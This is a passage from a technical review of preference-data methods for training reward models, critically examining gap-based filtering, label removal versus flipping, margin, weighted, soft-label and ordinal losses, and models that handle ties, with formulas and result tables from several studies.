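They also ran the filter in reverse and kept the pairs with the smallest gaps. The resulting reward models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. This is more likely to come from labels that went against the general pattern than from genuine near-ties, because a model learns very little in either direction from labels that are close to coin tosses. Training on a label that goes against the pattern raises the score of a response the model would otherwise have marked down, and the gap can end up near zero. If many of the small-gap pairs had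 such labels, the size filter worked partly by removing them.

The filter also helped when Lin and colleagues trained a Llama-2 7B policy directly with DPO. The policy won 73.6% of comparisons when trained on the filtered 60% of pairs, compared with 66.8% when trained on all of them and 62.2% when trained on the best random subset.

### An error in the derivation

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for removing small gaps. They compare the loss on a single label with the loss a developer would get by averaging over many labels for the same pair. If the usual winner has a win rate of p and the single label favours it, the two losses differ by

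(1 − p) × gap

They square this difference and average it over the dataset, which gives the mean of (1 − p)² × gap². They then rewrite this as a product of two separate means:

mean of (1 − p)² × mean of gap²

The first mean is smaller when win rates are high and uniform, so they conclude that pairs with wide, consistent gaps reduce the error.

But the mean of a product equals the product of the means only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here one determines the other, because the Bradley-Terry model sets p = σ(gap). Without the split, the squared error on a pair is

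(gap × (1 − σ(gap)))²

This is zero at a gap of zero, because the loss on an exact tie is the same whichever response wins. It peaks at a gap of about 1.28, where gap × σ(gap) = 1, and then falls towards zero.

| Gap | Win rate p | Squared error in the loss | Variance of the gradient, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.17 |
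| 2 | 0.88 | 0.057 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

By this measure, a developer should keep exact ties and drop pairs with moderate gaps. The mean absolute gap in the Llama-2 experiment was 1.28. If the gaps were accurate and followed the positive half of a bell curve with that mean, dropping the 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps would raise the average squared error from about 0.046 to 0.058. The derivation also assumes that the single label always favours the usual winner. If the label can favour the other response, the expected squared error becomes p(1 − p) × gap², which is still zero at a tie but peaks at a gap of about 2.4.

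### Whether gradients rescue the argument

Training follows the gradient of the loss rather than its value, so an argument from gradients might be stronger. The last column of the table shows how much the gradient with respect to the gap varies with the label. This variation is largest at a tie, where both labels are equally likely. At the start of training, when all the scores are equal, the average push towards the better response has a strength of p − 0.5, which is zero for a tie and 0.38 for a pair with a true gap of 2. Near-ties therefore add the most noise and the least signal, which supports dropping them when training is short or data is scarce.

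However, this noise averages out over many similar pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, p(1 − p) is also the Fisher information, which measures how much information one label provides about the size of the gap, so the labels with the noisiest gradients are also the most informative. Estimating a gap near zero with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels, whereas estimating a gap of 3 equally precisely takes about 2,200.

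The gradient argument therefore supports dropping near-ties only if the model memorises individual labels, if it has too little data to average out the noise, or if annotators make more mistakes on close pairs than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Otherwise, dropping them discards useful information. The win rates are still evidence that the filter worked on HH-RLHF, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the same on other datasets.

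### A simulation that never drops a pair

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, support filtering with a theorem and a simulation. The theorem concerns regret, which is the true reward lost by picking the response that the reward model scores highest instead of the best one. Up to a constant, regret is at most

(squared error of the estimated rewards)^(1/(3 − 2α))

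where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer prompts involve a close call between the best response and another. If the squared error is 0.01, the bound is about 0.22 at α = 0 and approaches 0.01 as α approaches 1, ignoring the constant.

Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores cannot change which response comes first. But the theorem bounds regret over the same kinds of prompts that α describes. Filtering removes close calls from the training data but not from users' requests, so it does not give a developer the better bound on those requests.

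In the simulation, Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network on 16,384 comparisons between two actions with known rewards. For between 10% and 80% of the pairs, they redrew each win probability at random from the range 0.4 to 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose with the share of altered pairs, as it did with two other reward functions. They conclude that filtering out ambiguous samples may be necessary in practice.

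None of the runs dropped those pairs. At the 80% level, a fair test would have compared the full dataset with the 3,277 unaltered pairs alone. Dropping the altered pairs would probably have helped, since their labels were nearly random and unrelated to the true rewards. But a developer with real data would not have the researchers' knowledge of which pairs to drop.

The altered pairs are also a poor model of near-ties. In a real near-tie, the two responses have similar rewards, so choosing the wrong one loses little reward. Luo and colleagues made labels ambiguous even when one action was far better than the other. A size filter could not pick out these pairs, because a reward model's scores depend on the responses and don't show whether a particular label was altered. The filter would instead drop pairs with similar rewards, whether or not their labels were sound.

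### Removing labels that models dispute

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. For each cleaned dataset, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO, so the results describe policies rather than reward models. They scored each policy's responses with a held-out reward model and used this score, the gold reward, as a stand-in for real quality. The table shows the average gold reward for the main methods.

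| Rule and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models dispute the label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models dispute the label: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six dispute the label: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six dispute the label: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
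| Lowest signed reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest signed reward gaps: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disputes the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disputes the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing labels by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. It also beat the uncleaned data in 26 of 28 comparisons using seven alternatives to DPO for training the policy. With four other base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, but it helped in only three of eight comparisons on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

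However, the gold reward model that scored the policies may favour the same responses as the committee that filtered the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of public reward models, notes that 16 of the top 20 models on a popular leaderboard share a base model or have very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their committee from that leaderboard, and the gold model may be closely related to its members. When they tried two other gold models, majority-vote removal came first in six of eight comparisons. On UltraFeedback, one of those models gave its highest score to the policy trained on uncleaned data.

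They also asked GPT-4o to compare each policy with one trained on the uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts. By that measure, majority-vote removal came first only on HelpSteer2. These figures count ties in favour of the cleaned data, so an equally good policy would still score above 50%.

Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models disputed cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing every label that a majority of the models disputed, a larger set that includes the first, raised the reward to 8.48. Unstable training may partly explain this.

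The benchmark also does not compare the cleaned datasets with random subsets of the same size. Two of the 13 methods ignore the labels and keep only about 6,000 prompts, chosen for their complexity or variety. Both gave better results than the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets, including HH-RLHF, where they discarded over 95% of the pairs. Some of the gain from majority voting may therefore come from training on fewer pairs or better prompts.

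Djuhera and colleagues found smaller but more consistent gains from a sign filter. They removed every pair in which a public reward model scored the rejected response higher, then trained Llama and Qwen policies with DPO. Both policies' average scores on 14 tests of skills such as knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets. The tests have checkable answers, so the results do not depend on a reward model's scores, but here too they compared the filtered data with the full data rather than with a random subset.

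### Why flipping usually did worse

Five of the rules in PrefCleanBench have both a removal version and a label-flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal produced the higher average reward in 16. Yeh and Li found many poor prompts among 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses were generic or contained made-up details. Flipping the label on such a pair keeps an equally bad example in the training data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

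Their setup may have made flipping labels look worse than it would for a reward model. Each policy first learned to imitate the chosen responses, which a reward model does not do, so a wrongly flipped label gave the policy a worse response to copy as well as a wrong preference.

The committee's advantage over GPT-4o alone more likely comes from cancelling out the errors of individual models than from split votes on harmful pairs, which is Yeh and Li's explanation. When both responses are harmful, they argue, a single judge has to pick one and will keep the pair about half the time, while a committee will split and is more likely to remove it. But removal takes at least four of the six votes, so if each model voted at random, the committee would remove only 34% of these pairs, compared with 50% for the single judge.

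### When flipping works

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had much more success with flipping. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and curated them in two stages to train reward models. In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked labels, using search engines to verify facts and language models to help test code. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In the second stage, the researchers used two reward models to sort the remaining pairs. They had trained one of these, the "gold" model, only on labels that people had checked.

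People judged samples of the kept and flipped pairs as a test of the sorting. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label.

| Reward model that sorted the pairs | Kept labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier public model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier public model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
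| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

Labels flipped by an earlier public model were correct only 57 to 61% of the time, less often than the labels it left alone. The full system's flipped labels were more accurate than the ones it kept. Yeh and Li's committee included a version of the 27B model, so their flips may often have been wrong too, although a vote of six models should be somewhat more accurate than one model.

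Liu and colleagues also found that, after eight rounds of the first stage, a reward model trained on the filtered pairs averaged 79.0 on a set of benchmarks, and adding the flipped pairs raised this to 83.0. When they repeated the process without human guidance, the filtered pairs gave 74.2 and the flipped pairs added only 0.3. Adding flipped pairs lowered the score in seven of the nine stages of that run, counting the starting point.

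The quality of the human checking also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had notes on what a good response should contain, search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2 points.

Two features of the project made flipping easier. Liu and colleagues had moved all the human-labelled data to the first stage, so the pairs in the second stage had machine labels, which are less likely to reflect someone's sincere but unusual preference. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in wording. Flipping suits the remaining pairs because a mislabelled pair about a factual question has a correct label to restore.

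The 92% may also overstate how widely people would agree with the flips. The gold model learned the standards of one small group of annotators. If the people who checked the flips came from the same group or followed the same guidelines, they would tend to agree with it more than outsiders would.

### Choosing the threshold

Whether to keep, drop or flip flagged labels depends on how many of them are wrong. If 60% are wrong, the labels are 40% accurate if kept and 60% accurate if flipped. Neither is much use, so dropping them is safer. A sensible rule is to flip only when the flipped labels would be at least as accurate as the labels the developer keeps. The full system in *Skywork-Reward-V2* passes this test (92% against 86%), but the earlier public models fail it.

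A developer can estimate what share of flagged pairs are mislabelled by auditing a sample. In the invented audit described earlier, too few of the pairs with negative gaps were mislabelled to justify flipping them all. The developer could instead audit narrower bands of the gap, flip the labels in the most negative band if nearly all of them prove wrong, and drop the pairs in bands with mixed results.

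The share to remove is harder to settle. Yeh and Li tried removing the 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs with the lowest signed reward gaps, and suggest that the best rate lies between 20% and 30%. Their results vary too much to support a general figure:

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
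| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

Only six of the 16 filtered versions beat the uncleaned data. On UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the average reward, and larger cuts lowered it further. GPT-4 supplied that dataset's ratings, so it may contain fewer careless errors. A developer who filters by a fixed percentage must also delete that many pairs even when far fewer have bad labels.

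Yeh and Li, like Lin and colleagues, highlight the best of several thresholds after seeing the results. The best-scoring threshold usually looks better than it is, because its score is partly due to chance. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of held-out pairs, with removing nothing as one of the options, and measure its benefit on another.

### What filtering costs

Filtering can unintentionally change the mix of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets and kept pairs with good prompts, high-scoring chosen responses and labels that matched a reward model's ranking. The share of information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% in TuluDPO, the strongest of the original datasets, to 28.5% in the filtered mix, and the share of reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Part of this shift comes from mixing datasets. Policies trained on the filtered mix also did slightly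 worse at following precise instructions than those trained on TuluDPO.

Djuhera and colleagues then put back 17,000 maths and coding pairs, which raised the Llama policy's average score from 54.2 to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, with prompts of slightly lower quality, raised it to 56.0, and the policy then followed instructions better than TuluDPO's. Filtering by the reward model alone gave a score of 51.7, below the 54.0 for TuluDPO. Applying the cut-off within each type of prompt would prevent much of this loss, though it would still remove the harder prompts within each type if those tend to have smaller gaps.

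Filtering by gap size also removes fine distinctions. During reinforcement learning, the policy often writes several responses of similar quality to the same prompt, and the reward model has to rank them. A reward model trained only on obvious contrasts, such as a helpful answer against a rude one, has had little training in ranking similar responses. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest this. They trained reward models on separate tenths of HH-RLHF, and the tenth with the widest gaps did not produce the best model.

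Near-ties can also teach a reward model to give equally good responses similar scores. One section of RewardBench v2 tests reward models on prompts with several equally valid answers. The main 8B model from Liu and colleagues scored higher overall than all 12 earlier models in their comparison, but nine of those models beat it on this section. This may be because Liu and colleagues favoured pairs with a clear winner, although the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

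Keeping every contested pair also has a drawback. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. They describe this finding as under-studied.

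## Using preference strength in the loss

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it. If annotators rated how much better the chosen response is, a developer can instead keep every pair and change the loss so that "slightly better" pairs affect the reward model differently from "significantly better" ones.

The losses in this section differ in how fast they fall as the gap between the two scores (chosen minus rejected) widens, and in whether they ever stop falling. The plain Bradley-Terry loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(gap) regardless of the rating, and this rate never reaches zero.

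### Margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to bring strength into the loss. Meta used a margin m for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

push = σ(m − gap)

The margin might be 3 for pairs labelled "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". When the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards is zero, a margin of 3 raises the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to that gap from 0.50 to 0.95. The magnitude falls back to 0.50 only when the gap reaches 3.

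NVIDIA's researchers multiplied the loss by a weight w instead, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*:

loss = −w × log σ(gap)

push = w × (1 − σ(gap))

The weights were 1, 2 and 3. A pair with a weight of 3 adds as much to the total loss as three copies of that pair with a weight of 1. Only the ratios between weights affect the best-fitting scores, since doubling every weight doubles the total loss for any set of scores.

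Apple's researchers turned the rating into a soft label p, the target probability that the chosen response wins:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

push = p − σ(gap)

With a soft label p, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = p, which is a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). Soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four ratings therefore minimize the loss at gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

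The table follows one slight and one significant preference through each loss. A negative push means that training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Slight, gap 0 | Slight, gap 2 | Significant, gap 0 | Significant, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Margin (1 and 3) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Weighted (1 and 3) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

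Only the soft label stops a single slight preference from producing a large reward gap. The margin makes the problem worse because it pushes the two rewards apart harder than the plain loss does, even for a slight preference. Weighting doesn't limit the gap for a slight pair on its own, but it lets stronger pairs outweigh that pair where they share features.

Soft labels, margins and weights all require a developer to choose numbers, but only soft labels have a target that can be measured in the way described here. If one annotator calls a response slightly better, the right target is the share of other annotators who would choose the same response. Having a second person label 2,000 "slightly better" pairs would estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. If the share were 0.62, the best reward gap would be 0.49, less than half the gap implied by a label of 0.75.

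### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model, using a test set with the same four ratings. The table gives the model's accuracy for each rating.

| Margins, strongest rating to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
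| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins added 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and subtracted 0.2 on the weakest. The average gain was about half a point with either margin size. Meta also found that margins pushed scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. It warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change.

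A small example shows where the extreme scores come from. Suppose 80% of annotators call A significantly better and 20% call B significantly better. The plain loss is minimized at a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which matches how people choose. With a margin of 3 on every label, the best gap rises to 4.10, which implies that 98% of people would choose A. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of A over B by about 3,600 instead of 16. The margin also widens the gap for near-ties. If the split is 60 to 40 and everyone calls their choice slightly better, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 0.41 to 0.73.

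As Meta's chat models improved, annotators rated more pairs "negligibly better or unsure". The margin for those pairs was zero, so the margins affected fewer pairs. Meta then dropped the margin for Llama 3's reward model, which Lambert's textbook attributes to diminishing improvements once there was more data. For the DPO stage, Meta went back to filtering and kept only "significantly better" and "better" pairs, according to its description quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). These decisions date from 2023 and 2024 and are better read as history than as advice for a dataset collected today.

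### A margin in the wrong place

A developer without strength ratings can estimate them. Wang and colleagues, who scored HH-RLHF with ten reward models, proposed using the mean of the ten gaps, μ, as each pair's own margin. "Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II" prints the loss as

loss = −[log σ(gap) − μ]

Here the margin is outside the log-sigmoid. Since μ is fixed before training, it only adds a constant to the loss, and the gradient is the same as for the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The later EMNLP version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), repeats the formula. According to the surrounding text, larger margins should produce larger score differences, so the researchers almost certainly meant −log σ(gap − μ), but it is unclear from the printed formula which version they ran.

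The corrected loss would usefully reduce the influence of suspicious labels. In the paper's data, the pair about studying for a test had a mean gap of −5.86, and its push at a gap of zero would be only 0.003, so training would almost ignore its label. The pair about a singer's home address had a mean gap of 9.16, and its push would stay above 0.50 until the gap passed 9.16, which is a very wide gap to require even for an obvious case.

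Wang and colleagues also give a loss that avoids the mistake. It converts μ into a soft label, p = σ(μ), so the loss for each pair is lowest when the reward gap equals μ. (Label smoothing with one fixed p for every pair addresses noise rather than preference strength.) The new reward model then learns to reproduce the average of the ten old ones. This can smooth out differences between them, but it adds no information from people. The studying pair gets a soft label of 0.003, which is nearly the same as flipping its label and carries the same risk to sincere minority preferences.

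### Learning where one rating ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels do not follow from any model of how people give ratings. They apply ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to the seven-level scale of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

The method starts from a line of possible gaps between response A and response B. Six thresholds cut the line into seven stretches. The middle stretch stands for "no difference", the next one on the right for "A is slightly better", and so on outwards to "A is significantly better", which has no upper end. An annotator perceives the gap with some random error and gives the rating for the stretch where the perceived gap lands. If a and b are the thresholds on either side of a rating, then

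P(rating) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap)

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Each gap between neighbouring thresholds is the exponential of a learned number, so it is always positive and the thresholds stay in order. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A, which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six.

Afsharrad and colleagues build two losses on this line. One is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(rating). Differentiating it gives

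push = σ(a − gap) + σ(b − gap) − 1

which is zero exactly halfway between the two thresholds. Suppose training has put the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images on the other side. For the slight preference, the push is 0.44 at a gap of zero, nothing at a gap of 1 and −0.44 at a gap of 2. The significant preference has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to −log σ(gap − 3). This is Meta's margin loss, with the margin learned from data, and its push never reaches zero.

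Their other loss, the all-threshold loss, adds a separate logistic penalty for each of the six thresholds. A gap that misses the correct interval by three levels is on the wrong side of three thresholds, so its penalty is correspondingly larger. With mirrored thresholds, the size of the gradient at a gap of zero equals the rating, which is 1 for the slight preference and 3 for the significant one. With the thresholds above, the loss for the slight preference is lowest at a gap of about 1.2.

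The sign rule printed in the paper for the all-threshold loss is off by one level for positive ratings, so it assigns "slightly better" to the interval for "no difference". For a positive rating, the loss should require the gap to exceed the threshold with the same number as the rating.

Both losses need a penalty on the size of the thresholds. If a slight preference has a score gap of 1 and lies between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, its probability is 0.24 and its loss is 1.41. Multiplying every score and threshold by ten changes the probability to 0.99 and the loss to 0.01, though the reward model ranks everything as before. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. They add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, and found that values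 of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked. In a run without the penalty, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. Fixing the size of the thresholds also fixes the scale of the scores, which makes it easier to choose a KL penalty.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead uses ordered categories to predict a distribution of quality ratings for each individual response.

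### Results against the simpler losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RM-Bench and RewardBench, two collections of pairs with an agreed better response. Averaging their results over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
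| Weighted | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |

The symmetric likelihood loss had the best average on both benchmarks and came first in seven of the 12 comparisons. No single rival did well everywhere, but a developer who tried all three simpler losses and kept the best one each time would have been only 0.2 points behind. The other two ordinal losses did no better than margins or weights, so ordinal regression alone does not explain the advantage. The symmetric version may have benefited from having fewer thresholds to fit.

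Each result comes from a single random seed, which is a serious limitation. Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of the noise by retraining the symmetric model after randomly shifting training ratings up or down one level. The model's RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.8% with 75% of the ratings altered, but was 84.6% with all of them altered. Since more corruption should not help, differences of 3 or 4 points can probably arise by chance, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

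The researchers call this noise "systematic" and conclude that the thresholds absorb annotators' biases. Their procedure does not test that, because it was equally likely to shift each rating in either direction, whereas an annotator's bias would always shift ratings in the same direction. A one-level shift also cannot reverse a preference, although it can turn a slight one into a tie. The experiment instead suggests that results on these benchmarks depend much more on the direction of the ratings than on their exact strength.

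The main comparison leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate test with one base model, the symmetric ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain model, and the ordinal model's errors had smaller gaps. This supports using preference strength in some form, at least on HelpSteer2, but again there was only one run of each model.

The ordinal model was clearly better at predicting the ratings themselves. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact rating for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The simpler losses reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%, after the researchers fitted thresholds to their scores. However, they fitted those thresholds on the training pairs, where a model that has memorised the labels produces wider score gaps than it does on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been fairer and might have narrowed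 the difference.

### Six slight preferences against four strong ones

Weighting labels by preference strength can reverse which response the loss favors. In the earlier example, six of ten annotators preferred A and four preferred B. Suppose the six each call A slightly better, with a weight of 1, and the four each call B significantly better, with a weight of 3. The labels for A then have a total weight of 6 and those for B a total weight of 12. The reward gap (A minus B) that minimizes the loss moves from ln(6/4) = +0.41 to ln(6/12) = −0.69.

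| Loss | Best gap, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Plain | +0.41 |
| Margin (1 and 3) | +0.40 |
| Weighted (1 and 3) | −0.69 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | −0.12 |
| Ordinal likelihood, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | −0.51 |
| All-threshold, same thresholds | −0.71 |

With the starting model and β from the earlier example, the policy generates A 20% of the time under the weighted loss, compared with 69% under the plain loss. Averaging the ratings before training has a similar effect, because six ratings of 1 for A and four ratings of 3 for B average to −0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for B.

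There is a reasonable case for this outcome. If the six would barely notice getting B and the four would be badly served by A, B does more good overall. A majority vote cannot take into account how strongly people prefer each option.

But the argument assumes that annotators use the rating scale the same way, and often they don't. HelpSteer3's two vendors, for example, used it quite differently. A weighted loss gives more weight to pairs from the vendor with stronger ratings, and to pairs from any annotator who favors the ends of the scale. The weighted reward model also no longer predicts how often people choose each response, because a gap of −0.69 implies that 33% of them would pick A, when 60% did.

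Developers can limit the effect of annotators using the rating scale differently by dividing each annotator's weights by that annotator's average, so that everyone has the same average influence per label. With an ordinal loss, they could learn separate thresholds for each vendor while keeping a single set of scores. Both corrections assume that the annotators saw similar pairs. If one vendor got easier prompts, its stronger ratings were justified and the correction would erase a real difference.

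### Ties as a third outcome

Some datasets record ties but no finer ratings. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle them decades ago, and Chen and colleagues apply two of these extensions to language models. The 1967 model of Rao and Kupper assumes that a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α)

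P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

This is the ordinal model with three levels instead of seven. The loss on a win is a margin loss with the same margin α for every pair, so it does not distinguish slight from significant preferences unless the developer records the slight ones as ties. On a tie,

push = σ(α − gap) − σ(α + gap)

which is negative when the gap is above zero and positive when it is below, so training pulls the two scores together.

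Davidson's 1970 model keeps a property that Rao and Kupper's lacks: the odds of A winning rather than B remain exp(gap), as in the Bradley-Terry model. It uses a parameter ν to set how common ties are:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap) + 2ν e^(−gap/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−gap/2) × P(A wins)

Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. When the reward gap is zero, the gradient of a win's log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 0.75 under Rao-Kupper and 0.50 under Davidson. When the gap is 2, the gradient for a tie is −0.67 under Rao-Kupper and −0.23 under Davidson, so Rao-Kupper shrinks the gap between tied responses about three times as strongly.

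With ν = 1, Davidson's formulas simplify to

P(A wins) = σ(gap/2)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(gap/2) × σ(−gap/2)

At this setting, Davidson's model works as if two judges compared the responses independently and any disagreement counted as a tie. Apart from a constant, the loss is twice the Bradley-Terry loss at half the reward gap, with a soft label of 0.5 on every tie. Christiano and colleagues treated ties the same way in 2017, on a different scale. A developer can therefore fit this version of the model with ordinary soft-label code.

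*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry model underestimates reward gaps when annotators cannot record ties. The proof assumes unlimited data from annotators who follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. With the tie parameter α set to 1.10, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77 and a true gap of 2 as 1.61.

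The earlier point that forced choices inflate gaps applies only when a model memorises single labels, so it is consistent with this shrinkage. The shrinkage is fairly harmless. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would lead to the same policy after a change in β, so the only distortion is that small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. The shrunken gaps also still predict forced choices correctly.

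### Tests of tie models

In the main tests of both tie models, Chen and colleagues trained policies with DPO rather than training reward models. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For one of two translation tasks, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a policy with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie.

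Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one response had won made the policies worse on all three tasks at nearly every distance from the starting model. With either tie model, the policies did about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model. These results remove the usual reason for discarding ties, but they do not show that ties improve the best achievable quality.

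Their measurements on new translation pairs are stronger evidence for keeping ties. The table shows the average gap and its standard deviation for β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

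The policy trained only on clear pairs had very large gaps on tied pairs, in either direction. Without near-ties in its training data, it had learned strong preferences between translations of almost equal quality. A reward model trained on the same pairs could well do the same, since its loss has the same form, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Their ties are also cleaner than most, because they come from an automatic metric and the clear pairs are the extremes of 32 attempts, which leaves few pairs in between.

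Liu, Ge and Zhu tested only small reward models in a simulation. The tie-aware model's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps than the Bradley-Terry model's, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF, which has no ties, using a DPO loss adjusted to undo the predicted shrinkage. This policy beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one language-model judge and 53.7% according to another.

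To create a dataset with ties, two language models each labelled the HH-RLHF pairs whose responses were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that the labels depend heavily on the labeller. The tie-aware policy's win rate over ordinary DPO rose with the share of tied pairs in the training data and was highest when all the pairs were tied.

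That last comparison confirms that forcing labels on ties does damage, but not that a policy learns anything good from the ties. DPO measures gaps relative to the starting model, so every gap is zero when training begins, and the tie loss has no gradient at zero. A policy trained only on ties therefore never changes. The experiment compared the unchanged starting model with one that DPO had trained to prefer arbitrary winners.

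### Learning weights from a target set

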